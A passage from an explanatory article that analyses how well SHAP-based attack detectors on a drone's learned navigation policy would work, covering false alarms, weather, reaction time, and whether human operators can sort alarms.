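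However, the errors are unlikely to be independent. The drone's detector classifies the SHAP values of the last ten steps together, so consecutive classifications share nine of their ten sets of values. An odd but harmless observation stays in the window for ten steps and could cause ten false flags in a row. If all 710 false flags came in such groups of ten, the five-flag rule would still produce 71 false alarms per flight instead of 0.05.

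The overlap could also improve detection. If the detector tended to classify all five steps of an attack the same way, its detection rate would be closer to 91 percent than to 62 percent. Hickling and colleagues don't report how the errors cluster, so we can't predict from the table how the rule would work on their drone. To find out, developers would have to record many hours of normal flight and count the alarms.

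Windows that don't overlap would share no data, but five windows of ten steps would take 3.8 seconds. Their errors still wouldn't be independent, because whatever causes an error in one window, such as fog, may still be there in the next.

### Weather, faults and new terrain

Unfamiliar conditions can make importance values abnormal even without an attacker, as in the lander tests. The cause might be the weather, new terrain or a faulty sensor. For example, the software on Hickling and colleagues' drone fills gaps in the LiDAR data by interpolation, so if a dirty sensor missed more points, the depth image would contain more interpolated values.

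The clearest evidence comes from a simulated car whose network had learned to steer by imitating a human driver. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) used gradient-based importance maps to predict when the car would leave the road. The team set the alarm threshold on sunny drives, accepting a 5 percent false-alarm rate, and then added rain, fog, snow and darkness. A score based on how much the maps changed from frame to frame predicted at least 96 percent of the failures in these conditions. Bad weather can evidently disturb the signal that an attack detector relies on.

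About two thirds of the warnings in those tests were false. Precision was 30 percent in the harsher conditions and 34 percent in the milder ones. The paper is inconsistent about whether it counted the false warnings in bad weather or on sunny drives, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the weather.

Whether a warning in fog is false also depends on its purpose. Stocco and colleagues wanted to warn of any danger, and a car that can't cope with fog should slow down whether or not anyone is attacking it. A detector that warns of unfamiliar situations would therefore raise fewer false alarms than one that warns of attacks, but its warnings would give the operator less guidance.

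Detectors that don't use importance values have the same problem. *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (2025), a survey of attacks on drones, warns that detectors can mistake a sudden change in the wind for an attack. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues, 2022) measured this effect on a simulated drone with a conventional controller. In a modest wind of 15 km/h, three detectors that compare the drone's predicted and measured motion raised false alarms in 15 to 20 percent of attack-free missions. The unnecessary recovery manoeuvres delayed missions by more than 10 percent on average.

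Dash and colleagues then added a second program that independently checks which sensors are under attack, using the errors from four previous steps instead of only the latest one. It reduced the share of missions with a false alarm to 5 percent and the average delay to about 1 percent. This is encouraging for rules that use several steps, although the second program also analyses the errors differently, which may explain some of the improvement. With only 20 missions per method, the number with a false alarm fell from three or four to one.

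### How quickly the alarm must come

The drone keeps moving while the detector collects more evidence. At 0.076 seconds per step, the detector's ten-step window spans 0.76 seconds, while a five-step attack lasts 0.38 seconds. When such an attack ends, half of the window still consists of normal observations.

The detector produces a new result at every step, so it doesn't have to wait for a window full of attacked observations. But it may be less accurate during the first few steps of an attack, when the window still contains normal observations. Hickling and colleagues generated a normal and an attacked example at every step of their training flights, so the attacked windows may have contained ten attacked observations each. They don't report how soon the first alarm came after an attack began.

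The time available depends on the drone's speed and its distance from obstacles. When the drone was two metres from an obstacle, the attack changed its rate of turn by about 53 degrees per second, enough to turn it 20 degrees off course in 0.38 seconds. If the drone's top speed is 1.5 metres per second, it would need 1.3 seconds to cover the two metres. An alarm after 0.38 seconds would leave almost a second to react, and one after 0.76 seconds just over half a second. The DJI drone that flew towards the umbrella at about 5.6 metres per second would travel more than four metres in 0.76 seconds, so the same alarm would come too late.

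These times assume that each step begins as soon as the computer finishes the last one. The steps in the simulation were probably longer. In one flight that Hickling and colleagues plot, the drone steered around an obstacle and lined up with a gap within 24 steps, which would take only 1.8 seconds at 0.076 seconds per step. If each step took half a second, a ten-minute flight would have only 108 false alarms, but 96 percent of all alarms would still be false. The detector's window would also span five seconds.

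Detectors often take several seconds to detect attacks that build up gradually. Dash and colleagues used a detector that adds up small errors over time, and it took as long as 15 to 18 seconds to detect attacks on GPS alone. When an attack altered all the sensors at once, the detector caught it in under 3.3 seconds. By comparison, Stocco and colleagues consider a three-second warning sufficient to avoid a failure at 30 miles per hour.

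### What the small layer gives up

The importance calculation could have taken far longer than any window. For the image-based detector, it took 13.33 seconds per step according to the results table, but about 21 seconds according to the text.

The recurrent detector avoids this delay by using the 48 intermediate values. The policy already calculates these to choose an action, so DeepSHAP only has to trace importance from the turning command back to the layer that produces them, without going through the slow image-processing layers. This took 0.019 seconds, about 700 times faster than the full calculation. Wang and colleagues used the same shortcut on their satellite images, with 1,000 values in place of roughly 350,000 pixels, but said only that it could make the method fast enough.

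Any attack that changes the drone's action through the depth image must change at least one of the 48 values, so the shortcut doesn't hide it. But the shortcut doesn't show where in the image the attack is. A map of pixel importance could show an operator that the drone is reacting to a particular patch of wall, whereas a person can't interpret a high SHAP value for the 31st of 48 internal numbers. The drone could store the depth images and calculate the full map after landing, when 13 seconds no longer matter.

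Even with the fast calculation, the drone makes 13 decisions a second instead of about 18 if it waits for the detector's result before acting. It could act first and check afterwards, but the action would then take effect before any alarm. Hickling and colleagues don't say what computer they used, and a small drone's onboard computer may well be slower.

### Whether people can sort the alarms

An operator on the ground might be able to dismiss false alarms, especially with an explanation of what triggered each one. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, tested this with 57 people who had experience with AI. The participants reviewed 20 verdicts from a program that looks for attacks in a drone's network traffic and flight data. The program was right in 14 cases and wrong in six, and its stated confidence did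 not help distinguish the right verdicts from the wrong ones.

One group received only the verdicts. A second could also consult a dashboard with SHAP values and other explanations, and a third could ask a chatbot based on the language model Llama 3.1 about the same explanations. Participants in the second and third groups judged each case before and after using their tool.

| Average result | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
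|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the program | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Corrected their own mistake when the program was right | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept their own correct answer when the program was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Made the correct final decision | 62% | 74% | 71% |

The explanations improved people's decisions, but mostly by making them agree with a program that was usually right. Someone who accepted every verdict would have been correct 70 percent of the time, almost as often as the participants with explanations. The chatbot group rated its tool slightly more useful than the dashboard group rated theirs, yet when the program was wrong, the chatbot group gave up nearly nine in ten of their correct answers. The statistical tests compare all three groups at once, so they don't establish that the chatbot was worse than the dashboard.

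The participants were reviewing past incidents, not flying a drone, and most of the verdicts they received were correct. With more than one false alarm a second, an operator couldn't read the explanations, and a five-step attack would be over before anyone could respond. Operators might then trust the alarms too little instead of too much. Drawing on research in power stations and factories, Axelsson expected most operators to lose faith in an alarm once half of its warnings were false. Attackers can exploit this distrust. Axelsson recalls old advice to burglars to break in during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.
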